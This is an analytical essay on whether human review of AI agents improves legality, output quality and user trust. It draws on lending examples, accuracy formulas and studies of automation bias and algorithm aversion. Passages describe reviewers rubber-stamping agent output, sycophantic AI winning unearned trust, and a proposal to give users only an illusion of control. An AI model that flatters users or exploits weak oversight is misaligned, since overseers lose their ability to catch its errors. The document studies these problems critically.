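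Approval times and edits differ in how much they prove. An approval after three seconds is good evidence that nobody read a twelve-page file, but an approval after three minutes may only mean that the officer was doing something else. Edits show that someone engaged with the text, though an officer can correct the greeting and miss an error in the applicant's income. Timing is still useful to a court, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention, since one decision will rarely show that automation bias was at work.

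Refusal rates are a weak measure of how carefully an officer reviews the agent's recommendations. Suppose that 1% of the recommendations are wrong. A careful officer who catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 1% of the right ones will refuse about 1.8% of all files. Over 400 files, that officer would refuse about seven, and a careless officer who refuses 1% at random would refuse about four. Chance could easily produce that difference. Planting 100 errors would distinguish the two officers much more clearly, because the careful one would catch about 80 and the careless one about one.

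Regulators and managers may also be tempted to ask for more refusals when the refusal rate is low. Green reports that the EU and UK guidance treated routine agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are solely automated. An officer who must refuse one file in twenty to prove her independence will turn away good applicants when the agent makes few mistakes. Testing her with planted errors doesn't create that incentive, because she scores well only by refusing files that are wrong.

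Hsu and colleagues distinguish profiles that a firm compiles from its own documents, profiles that it has tested in its own environment, and profiles that a qualified outsider has tested there. A lender that designs its own planted errors can make them easy to spot, so a court should give an outsider's results more weight. The scheme is a proposal that no regulator currently requires.

The law doesn't always require a high catch rate, either. Wei You Pan argues in The Business Times that a checkpoint may be needed for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, as long as the bank can explain which risk it controls. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, compared with 20–25% for the model's computation. Costs this high give a bank good reason to find out which of its checkpoints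 have any effect.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, doubts that these rules are justified. He collected 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in government. They include laws, official guidance, and documents and court cases about controversial risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another fourteen stress that an official must keep discretion over the decision, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

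He argues that people can't do what any of these policies require. Restricting solely automated decisions achieves little, because officials already make the final decision in most of the disputed cases, and where they don't, an agency can have an official approve the output without reviewing it. Giving officials discretion doesn't reliably help either. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges departed from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

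Policies that call for "meaningful" review suggest that the reviewer should be able to override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Explanations can make them trust bad advice more, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. He also sees a contradiction in adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than an agency's staff, then asking the same staff to correct its predictions.

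Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that courts have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, but if it is allowed to, the court's concerns about errors and bias remain.

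The rules can also shift blame to people lower in an organisation. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief said that the technology hadn't failed and blamed a "horrible investigation". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives worked badly, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system. A lender could likewise discipline the officer who approved a misread payslip and say nothing about the agent that misread it.

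Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to make a written case that the algorithm is suitable and that any planned human oversight works. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely make decisions that need little discretion, while people alone should make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, using the algorithm only if rigorous research showed that it helped.

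The agency would test how well people work with the algorithm, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it, and would keep monitoring after launch. It would then publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already handles surveillance technology this way. City departments submit reports, and the city council votes on them after a public meeting.

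### How far the critique holds

Green's evidence is stronger against relying on reviewers than against having them. He shows that people often oversee algorithms badly, mostly in studies that predate today's agents. But the earlier cost calculation showed that even a reviewer who misses most harmful actions can be worth paying for. That calculation, though, leaves out Green's main concern, that having a reviewer may persuade a lender to deploy an agent it would otherwise have rejected. The review can then leave applicants worse off even though it stops some errors.

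The AI Act also gives oversight a smaller role than many of Green's 41 policies do. Green was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, and he acknowledged that it included assessments before deployment and a few bans. The final Act intends oversight in particular for risks that remain after its other requirements are applied, so a provider can't lawfully skip those requirements and rely on a reviewer instead. But Green's main procedural complaint still applies, because Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee and doesn't expressly require anyone to test whether they do.

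Laux and Ruschemeier cite Green without replying to him directly, but in effect they propose a different remedy for much the same problem. They would keep the duty to provide oversight and make it more demanding. They argue that the technical standards now being prepared should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should have to keep up with that research. A warning in the manual would no longer be enough once research had shown that warnings don't work.

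This could be easier to achieve than Green's scheme, because it works through standards that experts are still drafting and doesn't need a new law. It also suits a private lender, which has no electorate to approve its software. Green says much of his analysis applies outside government, but for a lender, something like approval by a financial regulator would have to replace the public vote.

Laux and Ruschemeier admit that their approach is weaker on proof. To show that bias distorted a decision, someone has to know what the correct decision was. This is much easier with a misread payslip, which has the right income printed on it, than with fairness, which is often in dispute. In one of their examples, a provider of hiring software promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The software selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%.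 That looks like a breach, but with ten candidates of each sex, the software has selected three women and four men, which an employer might reasonably call fair. The answer may differ again under EU discrimination law, which depends more on context than on statistics.

They also agree with Green that the best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement, but they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require something so costly. For the lender, at least, the cost looks modest. At the earlier figure of $2 a review, having officers assess 100 invented applications would cost about $200, and the few days' work to prepare the files would add perhaps a few thousand dollars. Neither law states the catch rate the lender would have to reach for its oversight to count as effective.

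## Output quality: when a human reviewer improves the result

The quality argument for human oversight is that review improves results. This is separate from what the law requires, because a loan officer can give every file the legally required attention and still make the lender's decisions worse. If an AI agent reads a payslip correctly and the officer mistakenly changes the figure, the applicant gets a real human decision based on the wrong income.

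Quality here means how well a result serves the purpose of the person who asked for it, which is different from safety. A letter that thanks an applicant for documents she never sent is harmless but wrong. A program that removes duplicate records quickly and correctly may be excellent but still dangerous to run on the lender's only copy of its data.

### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can improve a result by catching an error, supplying context or preferences the agent lacks, or choosing among acceptable results. The officer catches an error when she notices that the income on file includes an annual bonus. She supplies context when she knows that the applicant's employer is about to close its local office. If the agent drafts two accurate letters, one formal and one friendly, she chooses the one that suits the applicant.

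Catching errors matters less as the agent makes fewer of them, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the agent may introduce more errors than she removes. She doesn't need to be better at the task to supply missing context or choose between acceptable outputs. An agent that reads every payslip perfectly still won't know about the office closure if its files don't mention it, and its accuracy doesn't determine which of two sound letters the lender would rather send. These contributions can also matter less if the lender gives the agent the local news and a style guide.

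People often don't know what they want until they see some results. In the aquarium task from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the ticket price varied from day to day. Three participants noticed. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest and the third only weekend prices. Each choice would be right for a family with different habits. In a separate task to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, one of the same three got five of the six and decided this was "probably good enough". Several participants changed their goal partway, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. The researchers expect user review to remain important for this reason even as models improve.

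The study's observations support asking users questions at least as much as having them inspect finished work. Participants liked it when the agent asked about unclear points, and wanted more such questions, preferably all at once. For example, a lender could ask an applicant whether she prefers a smaller loan or a longer term before the agent drafts anything.

### When corrections raise accuracy

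For tasks that have a right answer, a short formula shows when review helps. Let a be the agent's accuracy, the share of its results that are correct. The reviewer challenges a share f of the correct results, and a share w of those challenges ends with a wrong result in place of the right one. Of the wrong results, the reviewer catches a share d and repairs a share r of those caught. Accuracy after review is then

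**a(1 − fw) + (1 − a)dr.**

The first term counts the correct results that stay correct, and the second counts the wrong ones the reviewer corrects. Suppose the officer challenges 10% of correct files and introduces errors into half of those. She also catches 60% of wrong files and corrects 90% of the ones she catches. Her review raises accuracy to 86.8% if the agent alone is right 80% of the time, but lowers it to about 94.2% if the agent alone is right 98% of the time.

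In 1,000 files from the more accurate agent, 980 are correct and 20 are wrong. The officer challenges 98 of the correct files and makes 49 of them wrong. She catches 12 of the wrong files and repairs about 11. She is as careful as she was with the weaker agent, but she now has many more correct files to spoil and far fewer wrong ones to fix.

Review breaks even when the losses equal the gains, which happens at

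a = dr / (dr + fw).

With these figures, break-even is about 91.5%, but it is sensitive to w, the chance that a mistaken challenge spoils a correct file. The lender could lower w by letting officers change a figure only if they can point to the document that proves the agent wrong. The table shows the effect if this rule cuts w from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Agent's accuracy alone | After review, w = 0.5 | After review, w = 0.1 |
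|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 94.5% |
| 95% | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| 98% | 94.2% | 98.1% |

With w at 0.1, the break-even point rises to about 98.2%. Better detection helps much less when the agent is accurate. If the officer caught 90% of errors instead of 60%, with w at 0.5, accuracy with the 98% agent would rise only from 94.2% to 94.7%. A lender with a good agent should therefore worry more about unnecessary changes than about missed errors, at least where all errors cost the same.

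Errors often differ in cost. With the 98% agent, the officer introduces about four and a half errors for each one she repairs, so her review still saves money if the errors she repairs are more than four and a half times as costly as the ones she introduces. An £8,000 payment to someone who can't afford the loan could easily cost that much more than a delayed approval. The formula also doesn't count errors that a reviewer catches but doesn't fix. For example, the participants who noticed that the agent had guessed the aquarium's youth price didn't improve accuracy, because they never found the right answer.

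The four shares will also change as the agent improves. Reviewers tend to miss more when errors are rare, for reasons discussed earlier, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to see. Both effects would lower the break-even point. But officers who learn that the agent is usually right may challenge fewer correct files, which would raise it.

### Experiments with people, AI and both together

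Many studies compare people with AI help to people without it. A lender that already runs an agent needs to compare the agent plus a loan officer to the agent alone, and the two comparisons can have opposite results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

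The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One study used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

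They also found that the combination fell 0.27 short of the better performer when people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approve or refuse, but came out 0.19 ahead when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results concerned creation, too few to rule out that the true gain is zero, but the gap between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The same loan officer might therefore worsen the agent's assessments of applications, which are decisions, but improve its letters to applicants, which are closer to creation.

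Most of the AI in those experiments was simpler than the language models behind today's agents, and later work has questioned how far the losses generalise. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no clear overall effect either way. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the losses to the design of the experiments. Most gave participants little chance to learn when to overrule the AI, for instance from feedback on whether they had been right. A re-analysis of the original 74 papers found tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave such feedback. Loan officers would struggle to get it, because they never find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

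*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the exercise for generative AI and finds the same pattern. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, or 0.20 short after the researchers removed eight outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some errors are likely. The experiments also vary so widely that the average is a poor predictor for any particular lender. Still, the results make it hard to assume that adding a person to a capable model will improve its answers.

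An experiment on debt collection comes closest to the lender's situation and had a better outcome. American courts often grant a creditor a default judgment, a win without a trial because the debtor never responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 such judgments from Los Angeles and found that 4% had defects that should have blocked them entirely. Court staff have about four minutes to review each case, with a file of about 55 pages. The researchers built an assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. They had 66 law students review cases, some with the assistant and some without.

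Averaged over the seven requirements, the published figures give 88.4% accuracy for students alone, 92.7% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for students using it. The gain from adding a student to the assistant is small and not statistically significant. Still, an officer with the error rates in the earlier example would have lowered accuracy from 92.7% to about 92.0%, so these students must have changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, corrected more wrong ones, or both. Worledge and colleagues designed the quotations to make checking easy, and a student who can see the sentence stating the last payment date has little reason to guess. Students also had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff get.

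People can also improve results by choosing between AI answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with the help of AI teammates. People alone got slightly more than a third right. Someone who always picked the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right, but the teams reached 81.7%. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, so people rarely relied on their own knowledge. Results were less encouraging in a randomised medical trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026). AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

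### Agents that ask for help

Those experiments mostly concern single answers. An agent works through many steps, which gives a person more chances both to help and to overlook a problem. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tests what an agent gains from a person who has information it lacks. The paper's system, also called Magentic-UI, browses the web and lets its user edit its plan, take over the browser and answer its questions. Working alone, it completed 30.3% of 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require searching, reading files and running code.

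The developers then added a simulated user, a language model that commented on the plan and answered requests for help. When this user was a more capable model than the agent, the completion rate rose to 42.6%. When it was the same model as the agent but had notes on each task, including a human-written plan, the rate rose to 51.9%. Information about the task helped more than greater ability. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks with the informed user and 4.3% with the more capable one.

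Some of this improvement came from the simulated user supplying answers rather than steering the agent. If the agent gave no final answer, the simulated user supplied one, which happened in 18% of tasks with the informed user. The notes were close to a solution, and the simulated user sometimes gave the answer away despite instructions not to. A real officer seldom has a written solution to the problem. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a stronger model would leave less to improve. Because the experiment compares the same agent with and without help, it is good evidence that missing information can limit an agent's performance and that a brief exchange can supply that information. It is much weaker evidence of how well real people would do this.

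The developers also watched 12 real users. Seven edited the agent's plan before it started, usually to add their own preferences. The agent didn't always act on later changes, and one user complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to be able to propose a different action, not just approve or refuse the agent's. An officer who can only approve or refuse can stop a letter that offers the wrong loan, but she can't tell the agent which loan to offer. This study did not measure whether the users' changes improved the results. Shao and colleagues did measure performance with real users and, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that working with a person improved it, although 65% of the sessions with real users had communication errors.

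### Agents that still need people

Most of the evidence on longer tasks shows that agents fall short without people, which is weaker than showing that people fix the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on how the company's researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks.

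Some of those interventions probably rescued tasks that were going wrong. In others, the researcher may have changed her mind about what she wanted, or stepped in when the agent would have recovered unaided. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it can't show that intervening made success more likely. OpenAI also made the measurement itself, using an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. OpenAI could test what the interventions contributed by randomly assigning similar tasks either to agents that people are allowed to steer or to agents that they must leave alone.

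In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left agents to work almost entirely alone. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

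The agents had no trouble with the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing environments, but they failed at judging which results mattered and when to abandon an approach. One agent planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The graders may have been harsh because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but two questions are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

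Other AI systems reviewed the agents' papers. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the experts thought the choice of data or method was at fault. In the formula's terms, the catch rate d may have been high, but the repair rate r was close to zero. The AI reviewers had no good agent-written paper to judge, so Kirgis and colleagues caution that they may simply reject everything.

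A human reviewer might have improved the result by telling the agents to start again with better data, but nobody tried this. The experiment is therefore evidence that the agents lacked judgement that experienced researchers have, but it doesn't show how much of that judgement a reviewer could supply by commenting on drafts. An expert who has to choose the data, redesign the experiments and decide when to stop is doing much of the research herself.

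### More work than people can review

A reviewer can improve only the results she reads. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output per engineer with AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they become part of it. It reached the target after ten months.

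The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near half. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to about 84%.

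Suppose each review with comments raised accuracy by 6.8 points, as in the example with the 80% agent, and approvals without comments had no effect. If reviewers picked which changes to comment on at random, the average gain over all changes would fall from about 2.7 points to 1.4. The company's quality figures show no such decline. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

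The study is strong evidence that AI output can outgrow the time people have to review it, but it can't settle how much the missing reviews had contributed. They may never have achieved much. But automated review could have caught the same errors, the company may have labelled mainly its safer changes as AI-written, and some defects take longer than two weeks to surface. He and colleagues describe their measures as coarse and rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

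Reviewers' attention is similarly short in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and about two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing.

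If officers can't read every file, the lender has to choose which ones they review, and a good choice can make review worthwhile even for a very accurate agent. Suppose the agent gets 980 of 1,000 files right, and 15 of its 20 errors are among 100 files with some unusual feature, such as a bonus or a foreign payslip. The agent's accuracy on those 100 files is 85%, below the 91.5% break-even point. If the officer from the first example reviews only those files, overall accuracy rises from 98.0% to about 98.4%. If she reviewed all 1,000, it would fall to 94.2%. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that simple divisions of labour like this one are associated with better results, though they haven't shown that the division causes them.

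The lender's planted errors show how many wrong files officers catch and repair. To find its break-even point, the lender also needs to give officers files it knows are correct, without telling them which ones, and count how many come back wrong.

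## User trust: whether oversight earns it or only produces it

A lender can test its officers with planted errors and correct files to find out whether they improve the agent's decisions. Applicants never see the results, so they have to decide how far to trust the agent on other grounds, such as whether a person seems to be in charge. This gives the lender another reason for oversight, because an agent that nobody trusts will go unused even if it reads payslips accurately.

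### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The most widely used definition at the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See distinguish trust, the attitude, from reliance, the behaviour, because other things also affect what people do. For example, an officer with 400 payments due by five o'clock may accept the agent's figures without trusting them.

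An agent is trustworthy if it deserves trust, and trust is calibrated if it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds an agent's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

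Trust can also be about right on average but wrong for particular tasks. In the earlier example of 1,000 files, the agent was right on 85% of the unusual ones and about 99.4% of the rest. If an officer trusts it equally on both, her trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning it barely changes when the agent's reliability does. She will check too few of the foreign payslips and too many of the ordinary ones.

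The lender needs the trust of several groups, who know different amounts about the agent. An officer works with it every day and can learn where it goes wrong. An applicant sees one letter and can't tell whether her case is typical. The public knows only what the lender, the press and regulators report. Even so, a law that requires human oversight may reassure people by itself.

### An argument that a fake button would satisfy

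The argument from trust is that people rely more on an agent when they or someone else can correct it, and that the agent's benefits depend on people relying on it. It follows that oversight is worth having, apparently even if the reviewers never correct anything.

The first premise is about what people believe, so a refuse button that isn't connected to anything would increase reliance as much as a working one until somebody found out. The second premise depends on the agent doing better than whatever people would use instead. If officers read payslips more accurately than the agent, persuading them to trust it will make the lender's decisions worse.

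The argument therefore justifies oversight only if the agent and its reviewers together perform well enough to deserve the extra reliance. The lender can't establish this by asking people how much they trust the agent.

### A little control goes a long way

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016). They paid participants according to how well they predicted real high school students' results on a standardised maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

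In the first study, 288 people in a laboratory each made 20 forecasts. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. That share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20. People with some control also made more accurate forecasts and earned more, because more of them used the model.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't change them, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% at 5 percentiles and 68% at 2. Reducing the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. People didn't use all the control they had, and those allowed 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by an average of 1.33.

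The third study, with 818 people, tested whether the effect lasts after people see their results. After one round of forecasts, participants learned how far off they had been and chose a method for the next round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Part of that gap may exist because people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own and so hadn't seen their own errors.

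In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021), Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues replicated the main result with 157 German students who forecast share prices. Of the students who had no control over the algorithm, 44% chose to use it, compared with 69% of those who could change its forecasts by up to €5 on a share worth about €100. In a third group, who could change how much weight the algorithm gave to one of its inputs, 58% chose it. With about 50 people in each group, that result wasn't significantly different from either of the others. It remains unclear whether letting officers set an agent's rules beforehand would win as much trust as letting them change its decisions.

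Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that future work could give users only the illusion of control, to reduce their aversion without making the forecasts worse. If this worked, it would confirm that the trust doesn't depend on real control. A lender that tried it on its officers would also be deceiving the people it relies on to stop harmful payments.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same test-score task with 292 people, just over half of them students at a Swiss technical university. Participants chose between the algorithm's estimates and another person's, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Two-thirds chose the algorithm even when they couldn't adjust the estimates, and being able to adjust them raised that share by 7 percentage points.

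| Task and participants | Chose the algorithm without control | Chose it with some control |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 73–76% |
| Test scores, 816 people online | 47% | 68–71% |
| Share prices, 157 students | 44% | 69% |
| Test scores, 292 people, with another person's estimates as the alternative | 66% | about 73% |

The effect went in the same direction in every experiment, but it was much smaller in the last one, where people chose whose advice to take instead of comparing the algorithm with their own judgement.

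### When extra reliance is worth having

Sele and Chugunova also found that people who could adjust the estimates were more confident in the result, at 48 on a 100-point scale compared with 41, although the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 64% of the estimates that were fairly close to the truth but only 60% of those that were at least 26 percentiles off, and when they did change a bad estimate, they moved it less. They had no information that the model lacked, so they could hardly have known which estimates were bad. An officer with the payslip in front of her has a better chance of spotting them.

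A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if control persuades enough people to use a better tool. Let g be the agent's advantage over what people would otherwise use, and k the accuracy that their adjustments cost. If control raises the share of people who use the agent from u to v, average accuracy improves when

**v × (g − k) > u × g.**

The second round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third study gives rough values for g and k. People who used their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2, so g is about 6.3. People who could adjust the model freely were off by 20.3, so k is about 2. Free adjustment would have to raise use by nearly half to make up for the lost accuracy, and the rise from 47% to about 70% in the second study would barely be enough. People who could adjust by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9,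 so limited control did not reduce accuracy and any increase in use was a gain. These figures are only illustrative, because people chose their own method and the groups may have differed in skill.

If g is negative, the more people a control persuades to use the agent, the more harm it does. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, g was zero by design, so the extra use did not improve accuracy and could not offset the damage done by the adjustments.

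The limits that protect accuracy in these experiments would also defeat the safety purpose of oversight. If the lender lets its officers change the income on file by at most 5%, they may like the agent better and can't do much damage, but they also can't correct a file in which the agent has mistaken an annual bonus for monthly pay.

### What applicants say they want

An applicant can't adjust anything, so her trust depends on what the lender tells her about other people's control. When asked in general terms, people strongly favour human involvement. Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, and over 30% chose 100. The participants, surveyed in 2021, were mostly young people with a technical education, and they generally liked algorithms. The researchers say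 the answers match surveys of the general public.

The same participants had just taken part in an experiment in which human adjustments made the results worse, though they received no feedback showing this. They may not have realised that oversight could reduce accuracy, or they may have thought it worth the loss of accuracy. The difference matters to a lender because better information could change the first view but not the second.

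Telling people that a decision involved AI tends to lower trust. *LLM or Human* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI, mainly because using it seemed less legitimate. It also describes a study by Parshakov and colleagues in which participants preferred answers written by AI when they didn't know the source, but the preference fell when they found out. The quality of the answers hadn't changed, so it didn't cause the loss of trust.

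Mentioning a person may recover some of this trust, depending on the role the label gives them. *Label Over Logic* (2026) measured trust in the writers of comments that carried different source labels. Average trust was 3.69 for "Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human" and 2.93 for "AI", with 2.83 for comments that had no label. Each average is uncertain by nearly 0.2 either way, so "AI+Human" did little better than "AI". If applicants understand "our system assessed your application and an officer reviewed it" as AI first and human second, the officer may add little trust. However, rating a stranger's comment is very different from being refused a loan, and an applicant may value a reviewer who can change the outcome.

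All of these are ratings, which can change without much change in behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, tested labels on an AI system that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A basic label identifying the system as AI had no detectable effect. Two stronger warnings slightly reduced trust in its performance, by 0.11 standard deviations, and moral trust in it, by 0.16 to 0.18, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that people rated advisory texts highly, at 3.94 out of 5 for trust, with or without disclaimers, though they said the disclaimers had influenced them moderately.

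These experiments tested warnings, and a reassuring label might affect behaviour more. The lender could find out by mentioning an officer's review in a random selection of its offer letters, provided an officer really has reviewed every file. It could then compare how many applicants in each group accept the loan or send back corrections. An applicant who believes an officer has checked her income may be less likely to check it herself, so fewer corrections from applicants told about the review could be a sign that the label had produced overtrust.

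### Designs that people like less and need more

Officers' approval is no better a guide to design. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Some worked without AI. Others immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and its explanation. One version also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

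The remaining participants used one of three designs intended to make them think. They had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first and then decide whether to revise it, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. Compared with showing the suggestion and explanation straight away, these designs taken together significantly reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. Overreliance here means accepting a wrong suggestion when the person would have done better alone.

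People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder to use, liked less and trusted less. A lender that picked its interface from a satisfaction survey would probably pick one that lets more errors through. But lower trust doesn't prove that a design is better, because an interface that made officers suspicious of everything would also stop them accepting wrong suggestions. To judge whether trust has become better calibrated, the lender also has to count the correct suggestions that officers reject.

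The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Some officers could therefore still accept whatever they see even if the average improves, so the lender should look at each officer's results separately.

Dietvorst's participants liked being able to change a forecast, while Buçinca's disliked designs that made them think before accepting a suggestion. People can skip an optional adjustment, which may be why offering one earns trust so easily, and why that trust is weak evidence that anyone is checking.

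Studies of agents suggest the same, though fewer of them measure trust directly. People who wrote rules in advance for Yan's simulated assistant felt as much in control as the other groups but stopped fewer harmful actions. Reviewers who used the new display for a web-browsing agent were more confident when they missed an error. In a customer survey, that sense of control and that confidence would both have looked like success.

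Mitchell and colleagues describe other ways an AI system can gain trust without deserving it. Users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and they prefer sycophantic models to less flattering ones and trust them more. In an analysis of real conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that people gave favourable ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. This evidence is mostly about chatbots, but an agent also writes accounts of its work for its reviewer. If a well-written file note cites page two of the payslip, the lender's officer might trust the note without checking that page.

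Users may be right to trust and rely on an agent more if it has improved. Experienced users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in more of their sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists growing trust as one likely cause, along with more ambitious tasks and a better product.

### An appeal and a signature

The lender could run its agent in two ways. In the appeal version, the agent refuses applicants by itself and sends a letter that states the income it used and explains how to ask for a review. If an applicant asks, an officer who can change the decision reads the payslips. In the signature version, an officer signs every refusal before it goes out, usually within three seconds, and the letter says that a loan officer has reviewed the application.

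Catalonia already has something close to the signature version in RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Its users have one button to confirm the system's assessment and another to modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that they agree with the algorithm 96.8% of the time. They may still be checking the assessments, but because they never have to record a judgement of their own, they leave little evidence of it.

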